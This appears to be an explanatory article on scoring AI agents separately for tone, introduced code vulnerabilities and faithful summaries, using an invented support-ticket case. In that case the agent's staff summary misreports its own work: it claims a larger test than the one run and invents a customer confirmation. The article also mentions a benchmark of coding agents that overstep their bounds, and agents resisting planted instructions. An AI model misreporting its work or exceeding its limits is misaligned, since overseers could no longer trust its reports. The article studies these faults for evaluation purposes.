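# Scoring AI agents separately for tone, code security and faithful summaries

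## The three qualities and how an agent is graded

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies now give agents whole jobs. In one run, an agent may answer a customer, change the program that caused the complaint and summarize the case for colleagues. It can finish the job but still treat the reader of its message badly, open a security hole in the code or write a summary that isn't true to the record. Tone, code security and faithfulness should be scored as separate criteria, each with its own definition, evidence and pass mark, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

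### One support ticket

In an invented example, a customer of an accounting service has written twice that importing a tar archive of invoices fails above 50 MB. (A tar archive packs many files into one and stores a path for each.) The service's agent replies to the customer, writes a new import function in Python 3.12, raises the size limit to 200 MB, credits 20 dollars to the customer's account and summarises the case for staff.

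The reply reads: "I am sorry that you had to write to us twice. The import stopped at 50 MB. I have rewritten it and raised the limit to 200 MB, and I have credited 20 dollars to your account."

The new function handles ordinary archives, and the agent tested it on a 60 MB one. But it lacks the old function's check, which refused any file whose stored path led outside the import folder. The new function joins the stored path to the folder's own path and writes the file wherever that leads. This flaw, known as tar-slip, lets anyone who uploads an archive containing a file called `../../app/settings.py` overwrite part of the service's own program.

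The summary for staff reads: "Customer wrote twice that invoice import fails above 50 MB. I rewrote the import function and raised the limit to 200 MB. I tested it with a 180 MB archive. I credited 20 dollars. The customer confirmed that the import now works." The record supports the statements about the complaint, the rewrite and the credit. But it shows that the test used 60 MB, not 180 MB, and it contains no message from the customer after the reply.

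To judge the reply's tone, a grader needs to know the customer's situation. An apology for making the customer write twice suits this one but would puzzle someone who had written only once, and no database entry settles whether one sentence of regret is enough. To judge the code's security, a grader needs to examine it as an attacker would. Archives from honest customers import correctly, so ordinary tests pass, and the flaw appears only when somebody builds an archive to exploit it. To judge whether the summary is faithful, a grader needs to compare it with the source, because the summary is clear and plausible on its own and the invented confirmation looks just like the true sentences around it.

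### Tasks, transcripts and outcomes

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out the usual vocabulary for such tests. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria; here the inputs are the customer's two messages and the service's source code. A trial is one attempt at a task. Evaluators run several trials because agents behave differently from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

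The transcript is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. On the ticket, the sentence about 20 dollars is part of the transcript, and the outcome is the entry in the billing system, which does exist. A grader assigns a score to some aspect of the trial, and one task can have several graders. Language models and people grade from a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what to look for and how to score it.

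These scores apply to the whole agent, not just the model inside it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat deployed behaviour as depending on the model, the software around it and the setting in which people use it. They imagine two clinical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first collect the patient's medications and allergies. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference. Similarly, a service that runs a security scanner on every change might have caught the missing path check, even with the same model.

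### Programs, language models and people as graders

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds. The table shows the strengths and weaknesses its guide lists for each kind, and how each could be used on the ticket.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | On the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; little nuance; limited use on subjective tasks | Does a hostile archive write outside the import folder? Is the credit in the billing system? |
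| LLM judge | Flexible, scalable, catches nuance, copes with open-ended tasks and free text | Varies between runs; costs more than a program; needs calibration against people | Does the reply acknowledge the second message? Does the transcript support each claim in the summary? |
| Person | The reference standard; matches the judgement of expert users; calibrates LLM judges | Expensive and slow; often needs experts, who are hard to get in numbers | Do experienced support staff agree with the judge's scores for tone? |

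The guide recommends using programs where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to check the rest. But programs can also grade incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%.

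Anthropic's sample set-up for a support agent, which handles a refund for a frustrated customer, resembles the ticket. A program checks that the refund went through, and an LLM judge uses a single rubric to grade the conversation for both tone (whether the agent showed empathy) and factual support (whether its response was based on the policy it had looked up). Elsewhere the guide suggests an isolated judge for each dimension, which guards against the halo effect, where a grader's impression of one quality affects its scores for others. To combine the separate grades into a verdict, Anthropic mentions using weighted totals, requiring a pass from every grader, or mixing the two.

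### From a quality to a score

Operationalising a quality means turning words such as "appropriate tone" into a procedure that yields a score. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-level scheme from political science. The top level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by the word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The third level consists of instruments, such as rubrics, classifiers and rules for adding up scores, and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

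For tone on the ticket, the background concept includes politeness, warmth and formality, among other things. A systematised version might require that the reply acknowledge the repeated contact, avoid blaming the customer and explain the fix without jargon. The instrument could be a rubric with one yes-or-no question for each requirement, and the measurement is the number of yeses. Somebody who objects that the definition leaves out warmth is disputing the concept, and a support manager can do that without knowing how the judge works. If the objection is that the judge misreads jargon, the problem is with the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

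An introduced vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that wasn't in the code before the agent's change, so the grader has to check both the old and new versions of the import function. A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is true. If the customer was wrong about the 50 MB, a summary that reports the complaint accurately is still faithful.

### Reliable scores and valid scores

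Reliability is how consistent scores stay when something irrelevant changes, such as the run or the grader. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes validity as whether scores support their intended interpretation and use. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are not valid as measures of a person's weight.

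LLM judges can be reliable without being valid. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments, most of them comparisons of two answers. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but still favoured answers because of their position. Both are small or cheap models from April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no such bias. The high consistency was partly due to running every judge at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation. Repeating the judgments does not correct this kind of bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges that consistently gave wrong scores, each erring in its own direction, so more runs only made the biased estimate more precise.

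*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests validity more directly. Seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after the claims were edited. Three human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, such as widening the population a claim covered or deleting a "may", and which did not, such as changing the word order or making the style more formal. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, and on 21% of those that deleted a hedge. This is partly a trade-off, since the experimenters set each judge's cut-off to keep its verdict steady on at least nine in ten harmless edits, and a more sensitive cut-off would have caught more of the edits that mattered. Still, a judge that rarely changes its verdict will score very well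 on any consistency test, even if it misses edits that matter.

Whether an edit counts as harmless depends on the criterion, and this matters when scoring several qualities at once. Chen and colleagues note that a change of style should change a score for tone but not one for overclaiming. Rewriting the ticket's summary in a curt style, for example, should not change its score for faithfulness.

### Cohen's kappa

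Evaluators usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's. The plain percentage of agreement flatters the judge, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 replies as courteous or not. Both pass 80 and both fail 5. The judge alone passes another 10, and the person alone another 5. Observed agreement is 0.85. The judge passes 90% of replies and the person 85%, so by chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of them and both fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, for an expected agreement of 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The 85% agreement is therefore rather weak.

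Kappa has a weakness of its own. When the thing to detect is rare, as vulnerabilities may be, a couple of cases can change it substantially. If two graders each flag 3 of 100 code changes and none of their flags coincide, they agree on 94 changes. Chance alone predicts 94.18, so kappa is −0.03. If two of the three flags coincide, they agree on 98 changes and kappa is 0.66.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and just below zero on two others. The benchmark's developers attribute this largely to the rarity of some violations. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on summaries of court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 for the form of the summary, although the two sets of ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point.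 For rare faults, the raw counts are worth reporting alongside kappa.

Norman and colleagues report 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Much of the gap is probably because their agreement figure excludes items that people had called ties. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance alone would explain it only if expected agreement were about 0.69, which is implausible for labels that they describe as balanced between "A", "B" and "tie".

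A high kappa is only as reliable as the human labels used to compute it. Chen and colleagues built predictors that relied only on surface features of the text, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

### Whether these are alignment criteria

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and anything less than the most competent output counts as misalignment. Social judiciousness is about harm to society from systems already in use. Takeover avoidance is about future systems that pursue effects nobody wants and resist correction.

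Tone, safe code and faithful summaries fit the task-reliability meaning well. The customer asked for a working import. Nobody spelled out that an uploaded archive must not overwrite the program, or that the summary for staff should not report a confirmation that never came, but everyone involved wanted both.

The opposing view is that "alignment" here is just a new name for ordinary product quality or capability. Support managers graded courtesy and engineers looked for path flaws long before language models existed. Jha and colleagues point out that, for someone worried about AI takeover, fewer hallucinations just mean a more competent system, which may even be unwelcome without specific countermeasures. A definition that counts every shortfall in competence as misalignment does leave little difference between alignment and competence.

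Still, there is some evidence that doing what the user wants depends on more than capability. *No More, No Less* (2026) compared how often agents complete command-line tasks with how well they follow relevant cues while ignoring unrelated instructions planted in their surroundings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed similar shares of the tasks (73% and 70%) but scored 23% and 72% on this measure of task alignment. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tests how well models identify the task a user wants done. In both of the settings that could show it, 39% of the variation between models was unrelated to capability, though one of the two results narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance. Neither paper scored tone, vulnerabilities or summaries. Nor do they answer the takeover objection, since full marks on all three criteria would be no evidence of how an agent would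 behave if it had aims of its own to hide.

### What commercial toolkits already separate

Vendors have largely avoided the dispute and sell the measurements separately. Microsoft's Foundry platform has an evaluator for groundedness, its term for whether a response is based on the retrieved material, in which a model scores the response from 1 to 5. Code vulnerability is a separate evaluator under risk and safety. *Unlocking the Power of Agentic Applications* (Liu, 2025), published when that evaluator launched, lists tar-slip among the flaws it looks for, so such a toolkit at least tries to detect the flaw in the ticket's import function. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers faithfulness, correctness and completeness as three separate metrics for LLM judges (AWS, *Use metrics to understand model performance*). Its service for agents has 13 built-in evaluators covering response quality, safety,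 task completion and tool use, and customers can also write their own (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026).

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, counts tone among the human-like traits that agents often need and plain language models can do without. But tone is the only one of the three qualities with no evaluator in Microsoft's Foundry list, which does include evaluators for fluency and coherence. A team that wants to score the apology on the ticket therefore has to build a custom evaluator and decide for itself what an appropriate apology is.

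## Scoring tone and politeness

"Tone" covers several qualities that people often combine into one score. Politeness means respecting the reader's dignity and freedom, for example by not blaming her or ordering her about. Empathy means recognising what she has been through and responding to it. Warmth is friendliness, formality is register, and flattery is praise or agreement that the facts don't support.

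Politeness, warmth, empathy and formality can easily vary separately. A letter refusing a loan can be polite and quite cold. The reply on the ticket is polite and shows some empathy, since it apologises for the second message, but it is hardly warm. "Hey, so sorry, all sorted now!" would be warmer and less formal without being more polite.

Graders also find some of these qualities harder to judge than others. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) splits emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing, and compares two experts' ratings of each. The experts' agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and only 0.40 for endorsing. A single score for "support" would have hidden the low agreement on endorsing.

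### Face and the four strategies

Most attempts to score politeness start from the theory in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face). A face-threatening act, such as a criticism or a request, puts one of these at risk. How a speaker handles such an act depends on who has more power, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking.

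Telling a customer that she is at fault is a clear case. The service was to blame on the ticket, but suppose the import had failed because the customer's archive was damaged. The theory gives the agent four ways to tell her so.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | States it outright | "Your file is damaged. Export it again." |
| Positive politeness | States it while showing approval or solidarity | "Thanks for sending the file, it made the problem easy to find. It's damaged, so let's get you a fresh copy." |
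| Negative politeness | States it while playing down the imposition | "I'm sorry to ask, but the file seems to be damaged. Could you export it again when you have a moment?" |
| Off-record | Hints, and leaves the reader to work it out | "Files do sometimes get damaged during export." |

The table isn't a ranking. A customer in a hurry may prefer the blunt version. The hint accuses her of nothing, but she may not realize from it that she has to do anything.

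In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite messages from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, using each of the four politeness strategies. Two researchers then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Both agreed that it did for 12 of the 13 negative-politeness rewrites, but for only one of the 13 off-record rewrites, which hint at the point instead of stating it. In one case, an accusation against a named player became a remark that the others could decide for themselves what the pattern meant. The researchers often disagreed about meaning (kappa 0.14), so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is very wide.

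Negative politeness can subtly weaken a claim. Li and colleagues left it out of their main experiment because it works largely through hedging, which changes how firmly the speaker commits to a claim. "Seems to be damaged" is gentler than "is damaged", but it is also a weaker claim. If the agent has checked the file and knows that it is damaged, the gentler wording understates what it found.

### Counting polite words

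The older automatic approach looks for words and constructions that tend to make a message polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) built the best-known collection of examples for it, the Stanford politeness corpus, in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They paid people to rate the politeness of nearly 11,000 requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had sent one another.

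Each request had two sentences, the second a question. Five people, all living in the United States, rated each request. They imagined that a co-worker had emailed it and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because people use sliders differently, the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale before averaging the five. The average request therefore scores 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

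They then looked for 20 markers, using word lists and the grammatical structure of each sentence. Wikipedia requests that expressed gratitude averaged a score of 0.87, those that showed deference ("Nice work so far on your rewrite") averaged 0.78, and those with an apology averaged 0.36. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start, where it usually introduces an order, averaged −0.30. Requests with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, compared with 0.09 for "can you" or "will you". Those with phrases such as "in fact" averaged −0.38.

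A classifier trained on these markers and on individual words had to tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter, so guessing would be right half the time. On Wikipedia requests, the classifier was right 83.8% of the time, and a new group of human raters matched the original labels 86.7% of the time. On Stack Exchange, the classifier scored 78.2% and the raters 80.9%. But when the researchers trained the classifier on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5%.

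Even the better figures come from the easy cases. All five raters fell on the same side of neutral for 62% of the least polite quarter of Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. The researchers therefore left the middle half out of the test. Current agents are probably seldom openly rude to customers, so much of what a support manager cares about may lie in the range where people disagree.

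The corpus also consists of requests, whereas the ticket's reply is mostly a report of what the agent did. People who apologise in a request are usually apologising for bothering the reader, but the agent is apologising for a failure, and a classifier given only the reply cannot check whether that failure happened. Politeness also depends on the relationship between the two people. Wikipedia editors became less polite after they won election to a higher status, as the theory predicts for people who gain power.

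### Asking a judge for a grade

An LLM judge can read the whole conversation, including the customer's first message. The simplest way to use one is to ask for a tone score from 1 to 5. But unless the rubric defines the difference between a 3 and a 4, the judge has no set standard for choosing between them, and neither does a human rater.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System for Clinical Training* (2026) is about a clinical exam in which medical students interview a patient. Two annotators rated each of 12 dialogues from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fluency and coherence. They barely agreed, with intraclass correlations of 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement. These ratings are too inconsistent to be a reliable standard for an automated judge. On the exam's own yes-or-no checklist, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people moderately (0.41), and strongly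 (0.85) at the stations that involved only the patient and no documents. The sample is small and the checklist covered different qualities, so the yes-or-no format may not fully explain the higher agreement.

If a team does want a graded scale, it has to choose the number of points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, approached this with the statistics that testing companies use for exam questions. Their model assumes that each reply has a hidden quality q, and that the judge gives it a score of k or higher with probability

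P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring k or more, and a is how sharply the judge separates replies on either side of that point. The researchers gave each judge four nearly identical versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They fitted the model to the scores to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between replies rather than estimation error. They consider reliability above 0.7 acceptable.

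In one test, seven judge models scored chatbot conversations for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Their reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale. A 7-point scale gave no consistent further gain (0.81 to 0.97), and some judges were less reliable with it.

I would not read too much into the jump from 3 points to 5.

Some of the gain comes from arithmetic, because a finer scale lets each rating carry more information. The comparison does not show that 5-point scores match people's judgments any better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested that directly. Twelve graduate students and a set of models scored 150 items on three scales, and the models agreed best with the students on the 0-to-5 scale. Neither study scored politeness, although some of the 150 items came from a benchmark of toxic language. A scale of five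 or six points is a sensible default for tone, but nobody has shown that it is the best one.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, more detailed instructions mostly made judges less sensitive to trivial changes such as typos, and asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score often reduced this sensitivity further. When GPT-4o scored naturalness, their measure of sensitivity fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 with reasoning added. But when Llama 4 Scout scored coherence, detailed instructions and reasoning together raised it from 0.33 to 0.53.

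### Turning "be polite" into four checks

A checklist replaces the grade with yes-or-no questions that a grader can answer by pointing to words in the reply. Contact centres already grade their human staff this way. One question on a form reproduced in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) has three parts: whether the agent acknowledges the customer's concern, confirms that they understood it and signals readiness to help.

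For the ticket, "be polite" could become the three requirements suggested earlier for the reply, plus a fourth against flattery. The first column of answers in the table below is for the original reply, and the second is for an effusive version with the same facts: "Thank you so much for getting in touch, and what a beautifully organised archive! As our documentation explains, imports stop at 50 MB. I have rewritten the import, raised the limit to 200 MB and credited 20 dollars to your account."

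| Check | Original reply | Effusive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it acknowledge that she had to write twice? | Yes | No |
| Does it avoid suggesting that she is at fault? | Yes | No ("As our documentation explains") |
| Could someone without technical training follow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it free of praise unrelated to the problem? | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Counting markers would probably give the effusive reply a higher score. It contains thanks and a compliment, which belong to the two highest-scoring types of marker in the Stanford corpus, while the original has only an apology.

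The checks also show what the team has chosen to measure. The first covers empathy, the second politeness and the fourth flattery. None rewards warmth, so a company that wants a warm agent has to add a check for it. When a reply fails, the developers can see which sentence to change, which they couldn't learn from a score of 2 out of 5.

Graders still have to use some judgement. One may read the mention of the documentation as a reproach and another as a helpful pointer, so the rubric should include an example of each. The total also counts every failure equally, though blaming a customer is surely worse than praising her archive. And an agent can pass the first check by putting the same apology into every reply, even if it sounds insincere.

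### How well judges agree with people

Li and colleagues tested how well a judge, GPT Luna 5.6, could identify which of the four strategies a message uses. On their own Werewolf messages, it matched the human label in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.88. On a second dataset of 135 pieces of feedback on things like recitals and presentations, agreement fell to 70%, with a kappa of 0.59. There it correctly identified all 31 bald on-record remarks but only one of the 14 off-record ones.

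The researchers attribute the gap to hidden intent. The people who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker privately thought of the performance, while the judge saw only the words. If someone who would give a recital 0 out of 3 says "It was interesting", the remark politely avoids the truth, so it is off-record. The same words from someone who had enjoyed the recital would be mild praise, and the judge could not tell from the text which was meant.

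That explains only part of the gap. An accuracy of 70% on 135 items means about 40 errors, and 13 of those are missed off-record remarks. The other 27 or so must be among the 90 remarks that people had labelled as positive or negative politeness.

The 91% figure is also inflated, because it covers only the 43 of 52 messages on which both researchers had already agreed, which leaves out the doubtful ones. Most of these messages came from a model that had been told to use one particular strategy, which probably makes them clearer examples of it than ordinary speech would be. When Li and colleagues ran the judge three times on messages from unaltered games, its labels differed between runs for 81 of the 178 messages that it labelled as anything other than bald.

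For a support agent, the problem of hidden intent is partly solvable because the transcript records what the agent had already found. "Files do sometimes get damaged during export" looks like general advice, but it is a hint if the agent had already found that this customer's file was damaged. A judge given the tool results along with the reply can tell such a hint from a harmless remark, which it could not do from the reply alone.

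Judges did better on emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, two LLM judges reached kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 with the average of the two experts' ratings. On endorsing, they reached about 0.64, although the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. This doesn't mean the judges are better than the experts, because averaging two people's ratings cancels some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than a single person.

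### Where models and people differ

The feedback in that second dataset comes from Zhao and Hawkins (2025), *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. They gave people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) the same scenarios, in which someone asks for an opinion on a performance. Each scenario specified the speaker's true opinion, rated from 0 to 3 hearts, and in most cases whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both.

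Human evaluators preferred the models' answers to people's in 66% of comparisons, but the models still hedged when giving good news. People used more praise and less negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrasing, as their opinion of the performance improved. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener could take hedged praise for disguised criticism. In a related multiple-choice test, models told to be informative also sometimes softened a bad verdict that people would state directly.

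The preferred and rejected answers used much the same mix of strategies, with no statistically significant difference. So a grader that counts strategies, even accurately, may miss what people like. The researchers suspect that evaluators sometimes ignored the scenario and chose whichever answer sounded nicer. If so, the 66% partly measures how pleasant the answers sounded rather than how well they fit the scenario. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may hedge less.

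### Other languages and cultures

Apart from the French exam, all the evidence so far on judges and markers comes from English, and the Stanford ratings come from people in one country. A rubric based on this evidence may not work for other languages or cultures. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early system for generating polite speech whose indirect phrasings some people found rude, depending on their culture.

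In their own experiment, they varied the user's tone rather than the agent's, sending polite and rude prompts to five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and scoring the answers. English prompts worked best when courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when deferential and indirect, and Spanish prompts when assertive. This shows that models respond to tone differently in different languages. The experiment didn't measure what customers in Delhi or Madrid expect from a support agent, so its results are not a sound basis for a Spanish rubric.

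The study does support checking each language separately. This seems possible, since human annotators sorted its prompts into five categories of politeness and rudeness with an average kappa of 0.83 across the three languages. Some checks would have to be new, because Spanish and Hindi speakers must choose between familiar and formal words for "you", which an English checklist doesn't cover.

### An angry customer over several messages

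Suppose the import fails again and the customer, now angry, writes a third time and then a fourth. The agent opens each reply with the same apology. Each reply would pass the four checks on its own, but the repetition is maddening to someone reading them in a row. A grader has to score the whole conversation to catch this.

The rubric also has to define a good response to anger. The contact-centre form includes the question "Did the agent match the customer's tone throughout the interaction?" The notes beneath it explain that the agent may stay calm and professional with a frustrated customer, but that a robotic or scripted manner counts against the agent. Without these notes, the question taken literally would reward an agent for responding angrily to an angry customer.

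Angry customers are hard to recruit for tests, so evaluators simulate them with a language model. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tests seven agent models on complaints from five service industries. Its simulated customers have four communication styles, which vary in assertiveness and friendliness, and they become less responsive when the agent repeats itself or answers in generalities, such as a stock apology.

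It is better to give a simulated customer little patience at the start and leave the ending open than to make every test hard by scripting the customer to end up frustrated. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tried scripting the frustration with four agents and 500 conversations for each. About 75% to 78% of the simulated customers became frustrated whichever agent they dealt with, roughly six times the rate among real people, so the results could not be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones. When customers started with little patience and the ending was left open, their frustration depended on what the agent did.

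Evaluators can also divide a conversation into stages. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, analyse the early, middle and late stages separately, because the early stage sets out the problem and the late stage covers resolution and closing. The same division would suit tone, since an apology belongs near the beginning and by the end the customer mostly wants to know that the problem is fixed.

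*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that sells a Chinese matchmaking service's subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. It shows that results for single messages and whole conversations can differ widely. At 50 points in 21 conversations conducted by human consultants, the researchers had the AI write the next message and compared it with the consultant's. Each side won 19 times, with 12 ties, and the AI scored higher on empathy (3.86 against 2.88 out of 5).

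The agent did much worse in full conversations. In six of the ten that the researchers examined closely, it kept selling after the parent had refused at least three times. In seven, it expressed sympathy and then immediately gave a purchase link. The ten were not a random sample, but they illustrate a fault that no single message reveals. Under the team's revised rubric, an agent that keeps selling after three refusals always gets 1 out of 5 for pacing, however kind its sentences are.

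### Whether tone scores predict what customers do

The same study tested whether quality scores are related to sales. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 60 conversations between human consultants and parents on seven dimensions, each from 1 to 5. Company records showed that 25 of these conversations ended in a purchase. The table gives the rank correlation of each dimension with purchase, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The p-values are adjusted for testing seven dimensions at once.

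| Dimension | Correlation with purchase | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 | 0.027 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to pause) | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| Empathy | 0.178 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 | 1.000 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 | 1.000 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 | 1.000 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 | 1.000 |

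Empathy, the dimension closest to tone, had no detectable relationship with sales. But the sample of 60 was only large enough to reliably detect correlations of about 0.35 or more, so a modest effect could easily have been missed. The researchers put the uncertainty on each correlation at about 0.20 in either direction, so the ranges for empathy and pacing overlap. The evidence is stronger for pacing, but it doesn't show that empathy matters less.

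The weighted total of all seven scores had a correlation of 0.272, lower than that of either of the two best dimensions alone. Averaging a useful score with several uninformative ones can weaken the correlation, although the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

The direction of causation is also unclear. When a parent already wants to buy, the consultant has few refusals to ignore, so the pacing looks good. All 60 conversations were with human consultants, so the figures may not carry over to an AI agent, especially one that handles complaints about invoices.

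Purchase is a doubtful measure of good treatment. Half of a separate set of successful conversations showed signs of lost trust after the sale, and 43% mentioned a refund. The human consultants had all used scarcity to create urgency when the parents came to discuss the price. A company that tuned its tone rubric to sales alone could reward that kind of pressure. For the ticket, a better test would be whether customers who received high-scoring replies wrote again about the same fault or closed their accounts.

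## Finding introduced vulnerabilities by inspecting the code

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other customers' invoices. Engineers classify weaknesses with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue, which gives each type a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a file name from an external source points to a location outside the intended folder. The flaw in the ticket's import function is a case of CWE-22.

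A weakness of a listed type isn't always exploitable. A password written into the source code is CWE-798, but if it only opens an empty test database, an attacker gains nothing from it. Automatic tools mostly detect weaknesses by type, whereas the criterion is about exploitable weaknesses.

### What "introduced" requires

An agent's security score should count only the vulnerabilities its change added, and researchers can partly automate the comparison of old and new code needed to find them. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) uses an automatic tool to scan the code before and after each pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. It then matches the findings by rule and file and classifies each as introduced, fixed or unchanged. *SWE-chat* (2026) makes a similar comparison for real sessions with coding agents and keeps only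 findings in files that the agent modified.

This subtraction can miss a vulnerability that the agent introduces while working on the ticket. Suppose the old and new import functions both unpack archives with Python's `tarfile.extractall`, but the agent has removed the path check that made the call safe. A simple rule that reports every such call would produce one finding before the change and one after it, in the same file, so the comparison would class the finding as unchanged.

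Looking only at modified files has a different drawback in that it can miss vulnerabilities that involve unmodified code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one part of Wasmtime expect a new kind of index, but an unedited caller still passed the old kind. Each part looks reasonable alone, so the flaw is visible only when someone reads them together.

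Whether a vulnerability is new also depends on where it came from. The table shows three versions of the ticket.

| Origin | What happened | Introduced by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| New | The old function checked paths and the agent's function doesn't | Yes |
| Copied | The service's receipt import never checked paths, and the agent used it as a model | Yes |
| Left in place | The old invoice import never checked paths, and the agent only raised the size limit | No |

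A grader that scans only the finished code would attribute all three to the agent. Seven of the 265 cases that Yang and colleagues collected are of the last type, in which developers changed the code to repair or harden it but the vulnerability remained. An agent that does this hasn't introduced the vulnerability, but if its task was to fix it, the agent has failed, and the evaluators should record that separately.

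Sometimes a vulnerability results from more than one change. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) gives the example of one change that adds vulnerable code in a feature that is switched off and a later one that switches the feature on. The paper leaves such cases out of its test set. Under the before-and-after definition, an agent that made the second change would have introduced the vulnerability, even though it wrote none of the flawed code.

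### Vulnerabilities copied from nearby code

Agents read the surrounding code before they write, and they reproduce its faults. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this by keeping the task fixed and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

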